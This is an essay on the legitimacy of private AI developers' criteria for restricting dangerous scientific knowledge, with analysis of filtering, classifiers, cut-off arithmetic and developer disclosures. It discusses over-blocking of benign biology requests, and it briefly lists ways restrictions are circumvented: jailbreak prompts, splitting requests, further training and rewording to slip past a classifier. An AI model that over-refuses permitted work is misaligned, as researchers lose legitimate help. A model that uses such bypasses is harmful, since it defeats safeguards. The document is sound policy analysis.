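# Who decides which scientific knowledge AI models may hold: the legitimacy of private developers' hazard criteria

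## How a developer decides what scientific knowledge a model holds

Large language models learn to produce text by training on a great deal of it, including scientific papers and textbooks, and they learn much science in the process. The companies that build them, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), restrict some of this knowledge. A company can delete material from the training text, or it can leave the knowledge in the model and block the answers. Most restrictions concern biology, because of fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but they also extend to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (the four types are abbreviated CBRN). Each developer mostly writes its own hazard criteria, the rules for deciding which scientific content is too dangerous for a model to hold or give out.

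### Dual-use knowledge

Hazard criteria are hard to write because much of the science they cover is dual-use, meaning that the same facts can serve both beneficial work and serious harm. One example in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The venom of a Brazilian pit viper contains small protein fragments that make a victim's blood pressure crash. *Animal Venoms Targeting Cellular Mechanisms* explains that these fragments block an enzyme, which helps produce a hormone that narrows blood vessels and also breaks down a substance that widens them. Chemists used these facts, which could also help a poisoner, to design captopril. *Venom peptides* describes the drug as a miniature version of the venom molecule. Patients could swallow it, and in 1981 it became the first drug of its class approved for human use.

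The same is true of weapons-relevant biology, where the stakes are higher. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it targets. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives an example that sounds like an undergraduate exam question: which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. Whether it is safe to answer depends on who is asking and why, which a system cannot reliably determine from the question alone.

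### From criteria to cut-off

Between a rule on paper and a blocked answer lies a chain of decisions, and different people take them.

At Anthropic, staff first write the criteria as a set of rules, which they call a constitution, that separates safeguarded content from allowed content. The rules are meant for a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels text or requests as hazardous or allowed. In the summer of 2026, the company rewrote the biology constitution for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, and described benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, but Anthropic made the decision.

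Nuclear weapons are an exception to this pattern. Anthropic built a classifier from a list of risk indicators provided by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, whose staff had spent a year probing Claude for weaknesses. The agency also checked the classifier's labels against test prompts. A private company could hardly have written the list alone, because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

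A classifier then learns from text that somebody has already labelled as hazardous or allowed, and those labels settle many borderline cases that a written rule leaves open. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on about 198,000 documents for *Deep Ignorance*, a filtering study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Experts labelled the biology texts, and a language model labelled the general ones.

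Researchers at Anthropic had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they had Claude write some (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Claude produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A version of Claude that does not refuse requests produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public benchmark used as a proxy for knowledge useful to a weapon-maker. The working definition of "harmful" in that comparison therefore came partly from the specialists who wrote the benchmark and partly from a language model's answers to its questions.

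Engineers then train the classifier, and their choice depends partly on cost. The most accurate classifier that Chen and colleagues tried scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged (1 is perfect). It used a large model and was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so the researchers used a much smaller one, which scored 0.94.

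The classifier gives each document a harmfulness score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which documents are removed. A lower cut-off removes more hazardous text, but also more harmless text that the classifier mistakes for hazardous. Chen and colleagues reported their main result at a cut-off of 0.939, and they describe the choice as a way of tailoring a model to "our specific requirements". The written criteria do not determine that number, so two companies could adopt the same constitution and still train models that know quite different amounts of virology.

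The same choice arises for live requests. Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary for Fable 5 so that the classifier also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. At launch, this margin covered almost all of biology. The August 2026 revision changed both the rules and the boundary, and cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in the company's own tests. Wybitul expects the best level of strictness for such systems to depend on technical limits, legal liability, pressure from regulators and "business priorities", and only the first of these is scientific. In the filtering research, O'Brien and colleagues say explicitly that they did not address where the line belongs, and they used the existing WMDP benchmark as their target.

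Finally, the company also grants exceptions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, after the company has reviewed their governance and biosafety controls. Schemes that give vetted users capabilities the public does not get are called trusted access.

### Where the criteria can act

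A developer can apply its criteria at several points in a model's life.

Pretraining data filtering comes earliest. The developer removes text before training, so the model never learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues did this in two stages to save computing power. A keyword list cleared about 92% of the documents, and in the full version of the pipeline a classifier checked only the rest. Most filters keep or drop whole documents, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines filtering individual tokens, which are words or word fragments. A paper could then stay in the training data without its most sensitive passages.

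In unlearning, developers train a finished model further to overwrite particular knowledge, such as virology, while trying to preserve its knowledge of related biology. Many of these methods mask the knowledge more than they erase it.

In refusal training, developers show a model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining similar ones, without trying to erase any of its knowledge. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests that are explicitly harmful or would enable a bioweapon, and handles dual-use topics such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering under separate principles.

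Classifiers at the interface are separate from the model and check its inputs and outputs. When one flags a question to Fable 5, the system sends the question to Opus 5, an older and less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Finally, trusted access changes which of these barriers apply to a user.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) lists which of these methods appeared in the published safety frameworks of the Forum's members, the leading AI companies. The table shows those results alongside the weaknesses the taxonomy lists and those O'Brien and colleagues found in filtering.

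| Restriction | What the developer changes | In members' frameworks, July 2025 | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | The training text | Some | Putting the missing facts in the prompt; training the model further |
| Unlearning | The model's parameters | Some, still experimental | Light further training; certain prompts |
| Refusal training | The model's parameters | All | Prompts written to defeat it ("jailbreaks"); further training |
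| Interface classifiers | Software around the model | All for automated monitoring, some for custom-trained classifiers | Splitting a request into innocent-looking parts |
| Trusted access | A user's permissions | Some for staged release; identity checks only as a proposal | Stolen identities |

The last row has become outdated the fastest. Identity and credential checks were still a proposal in mid-2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI now both use them when selling to biologists.

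### Removal and withholding

Filtering removes knowledge, while refusals, classifiers and access rules withhold knowledge that the model still has. Most unlearning probably also withholds knowledge, since further training often brings it back.

Removing knowledge from a model affects every user. A model that was never trained on a body of virology lacks that knowledge whether the user is a student or a professor, and so does every copy of the model. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer has no control over a copy once it is released. The missing knowledge can still be supplied from outside. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built could use hazardous facts that a user pasted into the prompt. A determined person with suitable data can train a filtered model further, although the ones in that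 study resisted a good deal of such training. A company could also keep the removed material in a separate database and let a filtered model retrieve from it for trusted users only.

A developer can give users access to knowledge it has withheld just by changing a model's settings. For example, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". The public gets Fable, and organisations in the trusted access programmes get Mythos. Anthropic doesn't have to retrain the model to move a laboratory from Fable to Mythos, so the laboratory's wait depends on how long Anthropic takes to vet it.

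Most of the recent controversy concerns withholding knowledge. Fable 5 blocked ordinary questions from biologists. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic disclosed that it had banned working scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development, while conceding that it could not "assert that they intended harm". Such episodes are good evidence of how a company judges hazard, including which fields it treats as suspect, how wide a margin it wants, whom it consults and how fast it corrects itself. The same criteria may well carry over to training data. The filter that Chen and colleagues settled on was itself a classifier trained from a constitution, and rules that misjudge questions about toxicology would probably misjudge toxicology papers.

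Blocks are poor evidence of what knowledge any company has removed from its models. Fable 5 has blocks because it still holds the knowledge, and Anthropic's own assessment is that the model could give significant help to someone building a weapon. Several developers have said that they filter hazardous content out of training data, but as of August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues had found none that gave precise details of what or how much they had removed.

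Mistakes are also harder to notice and fix in training data filters than in classifiers that screen users' questions. A user whose question triggers a fallback can see that it happened and complain, and the company can count the complaints and adjust the classifier within weeks. When a filter wrongly removes a document from the training data, users get no message, the model is somewhat worse at some part of biology, and fixing it requires more training. The filter also can't take into account who will ask for the information, so the developer has to make one decision for every future user, which is difficult when the knowledge is dual-use.

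### Legitimacy and the objection

Whether companies should make these decisions is a question of legitimacy, which has two easily confused senses. A company has normative legitimacy if it has the right to make a decision that others must live with. It has sociological legitimacy, a notion that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, if the people affected accept that it has that right.

Sociological and normative legitimacy can exist without each other. Scientists might accept a company's hazard criteria because they have never heard of them or have no other model to use, which would do little to show that the company was entitled to set them. Scientists might also resent a properly constituted public regulator that had every right to set the criteria. Surveys and user behaviour provide direct evidence about sociological legitimacy, but a claim to normative legitimacy needs an argument about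 what gives anyone the right to decide.

The objection is mainly about legitimacy in the normative sense. A few private companies decide what people all over the world, including working scientists, can learn from AI. Nobody elected these companies, and they make money from the models they restrict. The objection is that they lack the right to impose their criteria, even where a particular criterion is sensible, because the people affected had no say in the criteria and have little means of contesting them.

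## The argument from legitimacy and the replies to it

In April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and offered it only to "qualified customers". In *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, a TIME article republished by Jaano Junction, Ostrovsky (2026) collected views on whether private companies should make such decisions. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thought they should not. He said companies don't get to decide how much pollutant they may put in a child's drinking water, because that is the government's decision, whether it does the job well or badly. Mark DeSaulnier, a Democratic congressman from California, saw a role for the federal government. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, believed the companies were sincerely worried about their models but still thought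 government intervention was unavoidable.

Others in the article were more concerned with the restrictions themselves. Many chatbots refuse to discuss which mutations make the COVID virus spread more easily. James Diggans, a vice president at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called this frustrating but "the right thing to do". Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it is harder to define a "legitimate" researcher outside American institutions. The Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) raised the same concern in Pakistan a day later. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that limiting access lets the company give verified users more capable systems sooner.

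Leahy and Diggans could both be right. Diggans thinks the companies have drawn the line in a sensible place, and Leahy thinks they shouldn't be the ones drawing it. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, a paper on the ethics of digital health, separates these two questions with the example of a trial. We can accept an acquittal as legitimate because the trial was fair, even if we think the jury got it wrong.

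Leahy's side of the dispute can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Any cut-off between allowed and blocked science depends on a value judgement about which mistakes are worse.
2. A few companies make that judgement for people all over the world, who cannot easily avoid its effects.
3. Nobody has the right to make such a judgement for others unless those others have authorised it or can hold the decision-maker to account.
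4. Nobody has authorised the companies to make it, and the people affected cannot hold them to account.
5. Therefore, the companies have no right to impose their hazard criteria.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise. The fourth premise is largely a factual claim about what companies publish and whom they answer to, while the other three need argument.

### The value judgement inside a cut-off

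A company might reject the first premise on the grounds that danger is a matter of fact, which its classifier merely measures. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument against this kind of view. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

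Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk, and more careful science doesn't eliminate it. Toxicologists who test whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals have to choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. Missed effects harm people exposed to dioxin, while false alarms impose needless expense on the firms that must control it. The toxicologists can't determine from the animal data how to weigh one group's losses against the other's.

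One might object that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is, and can leave it to others to act on it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Philosophers have argued about this at least since Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* concedes that Rudner's critics were right about his argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

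A developer doesn't need philosophers to settle this, because its software must do more than estimate a probability. It must either answer the virologist's question or block it. But if Steele's conclusion is correct, an outside expert panel that a company asks only for the facts about risk will still make value judgements in giving them.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on these judgements. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the harm of helping with a harmful request, and *B* the benefit lost by blocking an honest one. Answering costs *pH* on average, and blocking costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

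*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose an assessor puts *B* at 100 units and *H* at 1,000,000. The cut-off is 100/1,000,100, or about 0.0001, so she would block any request with more than about a one in ten thousand chance of being harmful. A second assessor agrees about *B* but puts *H* at 10,000. His cut-off is 100/10,100, or about 0.0099, roughly one in a hundred. Both assessors are honest and use the same formula, but their cut-offs differ about a hundredfold.

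In a hypothetical category of questions about growing viruses, one request in a thousand comes from someone dangerous. The first assessor blocks all of these questions and the second answers all of them. For each dangerous person, blocking turns away 999 honest ones, which does 99,900 units of harm. If stopping the dangerous person prevents a million units of harm, blocking prevents far more harm than it does. If it prevents only ten thousand, blocking does far more harm than it prevents.

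Two sensible people can disagree so much about *H* partly because they disagree about the facts. *H* is the extra harm expected because the model helped, which is usually far less than the full damage of an epidemic. Someone who could have found the answer in a library gains little from the model, and someone who can't do the laboratory work may gain nothing. Suppose an epidemic would do ten billion units of harm. If the model's answer raises the chance of one by one in ten thousand, *H* is 1,000,000. If it raises the chance by one in a million, *H* is 10,000, so the whole hundredfold difference can come from two guesses about a very small probability.

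Better evidence could in principle narrow that gap, but there isn't much of it. Batalis told Ostrovsky that people are known to commit cyberattacks, but "we just don't have that same sample size with the biological risks."

The rest of the disagreement is about values. Experiments can't settle how many delayed treatments are as bad as a small chance of mass death, or whether a catastrophe should count for more than its expected harm. The formula gives catastrophes no extra weight, so someone who thinks they deserve it would set a stricter cut-off. *B* is open to the same kind of dispute. When *H* is much larger than *B*, the cut-off is roughly *B*/*H*, so an assessor who values biological research ten times as highly as another does will tolerate about ten times as much risk.

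The formula also helps explain companies' behaviour. Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were very likely benign, which the formula justifies for anyone whose *H* is high enough. A fallback makes stricter blocking easier to justify, because the blocked user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. If the fallback reduces the loss from 100 to 10, the first assessor's cut-off drops to about one in a hundred thousand. Vetting can lower *p*, so a request that is too risky from an anonymous user may be fine from a known laboratory.

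Outsiders can't infer a company's values from a published cut-off. Chen and colleagues filtered training documents at a score of 0.939. If that score were the probability of harm, the formula would imply that keeping a harmful document is only about a fifteenth as bad as losing a harmless one. Presumably nobody at Anthropic believes that. The score reflects what the classifier learned from its labelled examples, and it need not match the chance that anyone gets hurt. A company that wants outsiders to understand its judgement has to publish its reasoning as well as the cut-off.

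### Who may make the judgement

The first premise looks secure, but it doesn't show that companies are wrong to make the judgement. Car manufacturers also trade safety against cost, and few people conclude that they need a mandate from the pedestrians their cars put at risk. Defenders of the third premise have to explain when deciding for others requires a special right, and what could confer it.

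Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, examine the legitimacy of bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund. In their view, such a body needs a right to rule, meaning a right to issue rules and to penalize breaking them or reward following them. If an institution has this right, the people under its rules have what philosophers call content-independent reasons to comply, which hold whether or not a particular rule is a good one. For example, a club member who has agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow even the ones that make little sense.

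Suppose a virologist is sure that a classifier has blocked her question by mistake, and she knows that rewording it would get it through. Good judgement in general on the company's part would give her little reason to respect this block, but legitimate authority, which is a lot for a software vendor to claim, would give her some reason to leave the question alone and complain through the proper channel.

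Buchanan and Keohane consider three possible sources of the right to rule and find each inadequate. The consent of states isn't enough because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better, and Buchanan and Keohane think a legitimate institution should normally have it. But it is still insufficient, partly because the chain from voter to international official is so long, and partly because democracies tend to neglect people who live elsewhere. Global democracy isn't available, since the world lacks both the institutions for it and a shared public that could use them.

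Critics who object that nobody elected AI companies need a standard of legitimacy that some real institution could meet. If only an election by everyone affected could give someone the right to set hazard criteria, then nobody has that right, including any government, because no government answers to scientists in every country.

Buchanan and Keohane propose an alternative, the Complex Standard, which still requires the consent of democratic states but adds several requirements. An institution must not persist in serious injustice. It must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better. Its conduct must roughly match its stated goals and procedures. Finally, it must give outsiders the information they need to check whether it meets these requirements, publicly justify its more controversial policies,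 and allow people to challenge the terms on which it is held accountable.

That last requirement is the most useful one here. Institutions that people call unaccountable are often accountable to somebody. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its biggest donor countries. AI companies similarly answer to investors and paying customers, whose interests may not match those of a microbiologist in Nairobi or the potential victims of an attack.

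A standard written for bodies that states create may not apply to a company. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, warns against assuming that one standard fits all institutions. In his account, what legitimacy requires depends on wider social norms and on the communities that must accept an institution's authority. What AI companies owe biologists would then depend partly on biologists' expectations about how others may restrict their work. Keohane has himself adapted the standard for places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, which fairly describes the world market for AI models. Still, a company starts from a weaker position, because no democratic state has consented to its criteria as states consent to a treaty.

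A weaker version of the third premise therefore holds. A company doesn't need votes to set hazard criteria, but it must be accountable to the people affected through means they can use. If this is correct, companies lack the right to set the criteria for as long as they lack this accountability, and they could acquire more of that right by changing how they work.

### A private product that users can leave

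Defenders of the companies may think that the argument from legitimacy doesn't apply, because the companies aren't ruling anyone. A publisher can turn down a manuscript, a chemical supplier can decline an order, and a textbook author can leave out nerve agents without a mandate. Scientists had no claim to Claude's help before Anthropic built it. Anyone who would force a company to supply what it sincerely regards as help with weapons also needs a justification, and probably a better one than the company needs for refusing.

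This is a good defence, but it would also excuse health insurers, and we don't find it convincing in their case. An American health maintenance organisation, which insures patients and arranges their care, sells a private product and decides what that product covers. The philosopher Norman Daniels and James Sabin thought that these organisations still had to justify such decisions to the people affected, and the subtitle of their *Limits to Health Care* (1997) includes "the Legitimacy Problem for Insurers". Owning the scheme doesn't give an insurer an adequate answer to a patient who asks why it won't pay for her treatment.

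The comparison with insurers makes the critics' case look somewhat stronger than it is. A patient without coverage may go without treatment, but a scientist can still turn to journals, colleagues and a laboratory when a model refuses to help. The case for treating AI companies like insurers gets stronger as research depends more on their models.

The strength of the private-product defence also depends on what a company does. It is strongest when the company filters documents out of the training data, which is a lot like leaving a chapter out of a textbook. Vetting laboratories, monitoring conversations and banning scientists who break the terms of use is much closer to ruling in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, because the company issues rules and penalises people who break them, so the defence is weakest for account bans.

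A related defence is that dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. There are several AI companies and many open-weight models, so someone who stays with a restrictive model has arguably accepted its terms. This would undercut the second premise, that people can't easily avoid the companies' judgement. But consent only counts if refusing was a realistic option. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about weak democratic states, which join the WTO because they have no realistic alternative. If the leading models all block the same topics, switching between them achieves little, and open-weight models only help if they are good enough for the work.

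The exit defence also fits badly with the reason for having restrictions. If an honest biologist can easily get the same answer from another model, so can a dishonest one. The extra harm from answering, *H*, is then small, and under the formula the company should probably answer. If the answer is hard to get elsewhere, the restriction may do some good, but the honest biologist can't easily get the answer by switching models.

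A company can escape this dilemma if honest users can get access that attackers can't, which trusted access is meant to provide. It works better for a university with a biosafety office and a contract than for the researchers Batalis was worried about, who are unaffiliated and work in countries whose institutions the company doesn't recognise.

### Good results and the absence of government

Some philosophers think that institutions can earn authority by doing their job well. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) argues that international law and institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds, even if they are not democratic and did not arise from a free and fair agreement. Applied to AI, the argument would be that developers know their own models better than anyone, can change a classifier within weeks, and may prevent a catastrophe that a slower,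 more democratic body would miss. If they protect people better than any alternative would, it seems perverse to deny them the right to set hazard criteria because their procedures are imperfect.

I find this defence the hardest to dismiss in principle but also the hardest to use in practice, because somebody has to establish that the results are good. Whether a strict cut-off has done more good than harm depends on *H* and *B*, both of which are in dispute. The two kinds of mistake are also not equally visible. A successful attack would be obvious, but a vaccine delayed a year by blocked questions would look like any other slow project. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to generate fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that some researchers thought this a wise precaution while others scoffed. OpenAI released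 the full model later that year, but nobody can say with confidence what harm the delay caused or prevented.

Outsiders are especially badly placed to judge because the company holds most of the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to the market for used cars. If a seller won't let a mechanic inspect a car, the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong with it. They argue that an institution that persistently withholds the information needed to assess it should likewise be presumed illegitimate. Lefkowitz, in his version of the good-results view, doesn't ask people to take success on trust either. He claims that we can reliably identify the legislative and judicial mechanisms that meet his standard, and a company using his argument would need to point to comparable mechanisms of its own.

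The defence based on good results also has to compare company criteria with alternatives other than having no criteria. For example, a company could keep the same experts and classifier but also publish its reasons and hear appeals. If that would protect people equally well, good results don't justify leaving out the published reasons and appeals.

Companies can also argue that someone has to choose a cut-off, since letting a model answer everything amounts to setting the cut-off so high that no request exceeds it. If no public body has set one, the developer must either do so or release a model that answers everything, and it would be odd to blame the developer for the government's inaction.

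Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution may be legitimate despite failing one or two of their substantive requirements if there is no feasible alternative, if doing without the institution would be bad enough, and if it has the resources and the will to correct its faults. AI companies can make a respectable case that they meet the first two conditions, but they need to produce evidence that they meet the third. If a company set hazard criteria only because nobody else would, it should be glad to hand over part of the job, so a company that lobbied to keep the job for itself could hardly claim that it acted out of necessity.

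Public bodies have sometimes acted. The US nuclear weapons agency supplied the risk indicators behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post drawing on reporting by The Verge, describes how Anthropic pulled a release of its Fable model in response to the US government and how OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the Trump administration's request. Both interventions concerned the release of whole models, not where to draw the line in biology. They also show that government involvement isn't automatically an improvement. The post's author fears that an increasingly authoritarian government will use such requests to shape how models describe the world, and scientists can't inspect or challenge an official's private request any more easily than a company's own rule.

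### The duty not to contribute to harm

The last defence goes further than the others, holding that companies are obliged to restrict their models. A pharmacist who suspects that a customer wants to poison someone must refuse the sale, and it would be absurd to tell her to wait for a vote. Likewise, a company that can foresee its model helping to kill thousands of people has a duty to prevent that, whether or not it has a democratic mandate.

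Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", their name for assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. This would be a fair objection to the claim that AI companies must protect the world from bioterrorism in general. It doesn't apply to the narrower duty, which concerns what the company's own product does. We normally think people are responsible for not contributing to a killing even if they have no special duty to prevent killings.

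I think the critic's better answer is that the duty settles much less than it appears to. The pharmacist has grounds to suspect this particular customer, but a company whose cut-off is one in ten thousand may refuse almost ten thousand honest people, some of whom may be working on vaccines, to stop one dangerous one. A duty not to contribute to harm requires the company to take *H* seriously, but it doesn't establish how much *H* is or how much other people should give up to reduce it.

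The duty also justifies less than full authority. It can permit or even oblige the company to block a request. But as Buchanan and Keohane point out, disputes about legitimacy also concern whether the people under a rule should treat it as authoritative. A scientist can agree that Anthropic must follow its conscience and still deny that she has any reason to defer to its view of toxicology. The companies are entitled to refuse clear requests for help with weapons. Their claim is weakest for the large body of ordinary biology near the boundary of what they refuse, where most of the honest users are.

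### Four tests for hazard criteria

Health care offers a practical way to assess such decisions. Daniels came to think that theories of justice are too general to settle which treatments an insurer should cover. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* explains that the important question is then whether the people who lose out can accept the moral authority of those who decided. Hazard criteria raise the same difficulty, because reasonable people who have seen all the evidence can still disagree about where to draw the line.

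Daniels and Sabin called their solution "accountability for reasonableness". *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* summarises its four conditions. The decision-maker must make its decisions and reasons public. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. There must be opportunities to challenge and revise decisions, and there must be a way to ensure that the other three conditions are met. These conditions correspond fairly well to the four remedies proposed for hazard criteria.

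| Condition | Corresponding remedy | Test for a company's hazard criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Published criteria | Can an outside scientist read the rules and the reasons for them, and use them to predict how the company would treat a new request? |
| Relevant reasons | Outside expert panels | Do the reasons concern only the chance of harm, its severity and the cost of blocking, and has someone independent checked them? |
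| Appeal and revision | Appeal routes for scientists | Can a blocked or banned scientist get a reasoned answer from someone able to reverse the decision, and can a good argument change the rule for everyone? |
| Enforcement | Government involvement | Can someone outside the company impose a cost on it for neglecting the other three? |

The publicity requirement is harder to meet here than in a hospital. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which describes the framework for a study of a Ugandan hospital, states that "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned". But publishing a detailed list of the facts most useful for building a weapon would help anyone who wanted to build one. Buchanan and Keohane's version suits this case better because it sets a very strong presumption of openness that good reasons can override. A company could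 publish its categories and its reasoning and show the sensitive details only to independent reviewers. It would then meet most of the requirement and could defend its failure to meet the rest.

The match between the relevant-reasons condition and expert panels is the loosest. Specialists can estimate how much an answer would help an attacker, which bears on *H*, but they have no special authority on how much delayed research is worth a given reduction in risk. Two competent panels might disagree, with virologists leaning towards openness and biosecurity officials towards caution. The condition also refers to fair-minded people, a wider group than experts. It does at least rule out some reasons, such as a company's commercial grounds for a stricter or looser line on what is hazardous.

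*Inequitable access to healthcare in Africa* lists three functions of appeals: they give people a form of due process, they let those affected improve the decisions, and they teach the public why limits are necessary. A company could provide a button for reporting wrongly blocked questions and use the reports to adjust its classifier, but never reply to anyone. This would serve the second function without the first. To pass the test, the company would have to reply to people as well as use their reports.

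Enforcement needn't come from a government, because the framework accepts voluntary as well as public regulation. An industry body could qualify if it had some real power over its members. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* shows how researchers can grade an institution on this condition by degree rather than as pass or fail. It examined an Israeli committee that advises on health spending, as it stood in 1999, 2010 and 2019. In all three years, public regulation did not require the committee to publish its decisions or reasons, and the rules on appeals were only partly adequate. Public support for the committee nevertheless remained stable, which the study attributes mainly to its professionalism and transparency. People can evidently accept an institution whose openness is voluntary.

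## What developers publish about their hazard criteria

A company passes the publicity test if it lets outsiders predict how it would treat a new case. Most of the evidence on whether any company does this is in the documents, called model cards or system cards, that developers release with their models. Companies write these documents about themselves, so they are better evidence of what a company will disclose than of what it did.

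A developer can disclose its filtering of training data at four levels. It can say that it filters, list the topics it filters, and publish the labelling rules it uses to decide whether a document falls under one of those topics. It can also report error rates, meaning how much harmless text the filter removes and how much hazardous text it misses.

A developer that publishes a list of hazardous topics still needs labelling rules to specify which documents each topic covers. Anthrax, for example, would be on anyone's list, but the bacterium that causes it, *Bacillus anthracis*, has close relatives that government control lists leave out, including *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which farmers use as an insecticide. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, a study of how to recognise dangerous genetic sequences, uses test sets that contain both the regulated bacteria and their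 unregulated relatives. A developer that lists "anthrax" hasn't yet said whether a paper about the insecticide stays in the training data.

### OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI can't add safeguards to such models or revoke access after release. What is left out of their training therefore matters more than it does for ChatGPT.

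The card's section on training data covers the filter in one sentence. OpenAI filtered for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an older closed model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* says the company used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a general tool for flagging harmful content, to remove, for example, child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN. CBRN could cover anything from a recipe for nerve gas to a textbook chapter on influenza. Neither passage breaks the term down into topics, explains how OpenAI labelled borderline documents or reports how much text it removed.

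OpenAI said the filter was meant to make the model safer, but it did not explain why this particular filter suited an open-weight model. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI described filtering as an additional layer of defence and said that most effective mitigation happens after pretraining. That makes sense for a closed model, where the company controls the later safeguards, but users of an open-weight model can remove them. OpenAI did test what gpt-oss could do and judged it to be below the company's threshold for high biological risk. That result supports releasing the model, but it doesn't show whether the filter removed too much or too little.

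The card's section on training data leaves out a second cut. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that the company reduced several biology-related datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way. The two models performed about equally well on biology tests, and the researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

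This is somewhat reassuring for biologists, since removing half of those datasets apparently did little harm to the model's performance. But the comparison concerns the halving, so it doesn't measure the CBRN filter's effect. The two models also differ in other ways, which could hide a modest loss. And Wallace and colleagues don't name the datasets, so a parasitologist can't find out whether OpenAI reduced the data from her field.

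An outside researcher could download gpt-oss and test it. But if it failed a question about malaria, she couldn't tell whether the filter had removed the answer, the halving of training data had made it rarer, or the model was too small to have retained it. Outsiders can dispute OpenAI's decision to filter, but they don't know enough to dispute its criteria for what to remove.

### Models trained on genes and proteins

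Developers of specialised biology models have disclosed considerably more. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, 2025) introduced ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale that learns from proteins and can design new ones. The company released a smaller version, ESM3-open, for anyone to download. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on another biology model, EvolutionaryScale filtered viral sequences and "select agents" (pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates) out of the open version's training data. The company also removed the open model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

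EvolutionaryScale took part of this rule from the government's list of select agents, which anyone can look up and challenge with the government. The company itself chose to exclude viruses, a far broader restriction, since most viruses don't infect people. Leaving out viral proteins noticeably reduced ESM3's performance on virus-related benchmarks, making it less useful to virologists. They can measure the reduction on the open version, but the largest ESM3 model is closed.

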